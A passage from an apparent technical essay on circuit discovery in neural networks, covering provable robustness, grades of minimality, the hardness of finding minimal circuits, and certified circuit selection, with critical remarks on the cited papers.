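| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 |

The percentages leave out cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10.

This guarantee is weak when the region is small. If ε were zero, the removed components would keep exactly the values they have in the full network, and every circuit would pass, even an empty one. Something similar happened in a later MNIST experiment that required both kinds of robustness, when pruning once returned an empty circuit. This weakness would also explain why the provable MNIST circuits are smaller than those found with zeros, and why they shrink to 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005.

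A nearly identical image still contains the information the task needs, unlike the corrupted prompts used in resample ablation. Patching robustness in a small region therefore shows that the circuit tolerates small changes elsewhere in the network, but the circuit may still omit parts the behaviour requires.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also ask how small a proven circuit is, and distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example network outputs the XOR of six components, so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit works if it also outputs x₂ on every input.

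| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The paper gives a circuit containing v₁ to v₅ as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal.

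Even the stricter grades of minimality can allow several circuits. This network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The pairs {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} have no components in common, yet both would pass verification. Cardinal minimality selects v₁ here, but it can produce a tie, as between heads A and B in the earlier network with output min(1, a + b). The provable method still prunes in a fixed order, and that order determines which valid circuit it returns.

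### When a greedy pass is enough

ACDC guarantees none of the stricter grades. Repeating the greedy pass until no single component can go does guarantee local minimality for a fixed condition on the total error, but it can miss pairs whose effects cancel, like the two opposing signals in the earlier example. Hadad and colleagues use a network that outputs

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1.

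The first two terms come from separate neurons and cancel, so the output is the third term, x. Removing the first neuron gives 0, removing the second gives 2x, and removing the third term also gives 0. Greedy pruning therefore keeps all three, although the third term alone gives x.

If the condition is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, then a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose that a smaller working circuit C′ lies inside the final circuit C, and take a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the algorithm tested c, the circuit without c still contained all of C′. By monotonicity that circuit would have worked, so the algorithm would have removed c. The argument does not apply to the ReLU network because x works alone but stops working when one of the two neurons is added.

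Hadad and colleagues prove that their condition is monotonic if it requires both input and patching robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and the possible activations are "closed under concatenation". The last requirement means that a single image in the region could produce any combination in which some components take their values from one image and the rest from another.

An ordinary layered network can't meet this requirement unless its later layers are constant over the region. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so first-layer values from one image are usually inconsistent with second-layer values from another. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for networks like the MNIST one.

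A stricter condition would avoid the problem. The verifier could let each removed component take any value in its own range, independently of the others. Each range would have to include every value that the component could take as earlier components vary. A smaller circuit that passes would then have passed every case in the test for a larger one. Circuits would probably have to be bigger to pass.

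Monotonicity can also be used to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that meets this condition is a smallest circuit. For min(1, a + b), the blocking set is {A, B}, so either head alone is a smallest circuit. If the calculation uses only blocking sets of up to three components, it gives a lower limit on circuit size. In tests on 50 MNIST images, no circuit was smaller than this limit, and some greedy circuits reached it.

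Without monotonicity, the limit can be wrong. In the ReLU network, each of the three terms is a blocking set by itself, so the calculation gives a minimum of three components when one is enough.

### How hard is the search?

The grades of minimality differ greatly in how many tests they need. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 tests. It removes the first half of a list of edges, then moves the cut forward if the circuit still works and back if it doesn't, until removing one more edge would break the circuit. A single greedy pass takes 32,491 tests. Repeating the pass until the circuit is locally minimal takes about 528 million tests in the worst case, where each pass removes only one edge.

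Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. Choosing the smallest collection that shares a member with every blocking set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Even proving that a single circuit is robust is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The binary search comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), which Hadad and colleagues cite among the works showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute.

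Earlier work supports this. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) distinguishes a minimal sub-circuit with the same behaviour from a minimum one, which has the fewest neurons. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports that the task it studies is hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and is also hard to approximate.

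These worst-case results give no reason to expect that a fast method will always find the smallest circuit, but one might still do so for most trained networks. Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers often handle the blocking-set problem well. Greedy search is fast because it only has to reach a weaker grade of minimality.

### Certifying the selection

Anani and colleagues address the stability of the edges themselves. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

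1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
4. Keep a component if its share of the runs is reliably above a cutoff q, exclude it if its share is reliably below 1 − q, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit leaves out the components on which the method abstains.

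The certificate covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − q) / log p⌋.

The formula comes from bounding how much the edits can change a component's share. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r edited examples and the edits make no difference, so the share can change by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above q therefore stays above one half as long as q − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. In the image experiments, q was 0.95 and p was 0.6, so r was 1.

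Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that a component in the certified circuit stays there after the edits, but their proof shows only that it keeps a majority. With these settings, one edit could lower a component's share from 0.96 to 0.56. The component would still have a majority, but the method would abstain on it, so the certified circuit would change.

The reported values of r are much larger for GPT-2 small, reaching 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts. These values come from deleting each prompt with probability p = 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37% of the runs. An edge can't appear in 95% of the circuits unless it appears in most of those from empty runs, so the certificate depends on how the software treats an empty dataset. If p were 1, every run would be empty and the result would be perfectly stable, but it would contain no information about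 the task.

On IOI, the certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. In an image network, certified circuits for single classes scored 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. But this test used only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. Across 40 repetitions that differed only in their random deletions, the certified circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The repetitions all used the same images, so this figure doesn't measure agreement on fresh data.

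Anani and colleagues didn't test their method on ACDC, which would be a harder case. If ACDC kept two substitutes equally often, the method would drop both, as a strict vote would, and the certified circuit might fail. Certifying ACDC's circuits would also take much more computation. In the image tests, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one because the software calculated each image's scores once and reused them. ACDC's measurements depend on which edges it has already removed, so it would need close to 1,000 full runs.
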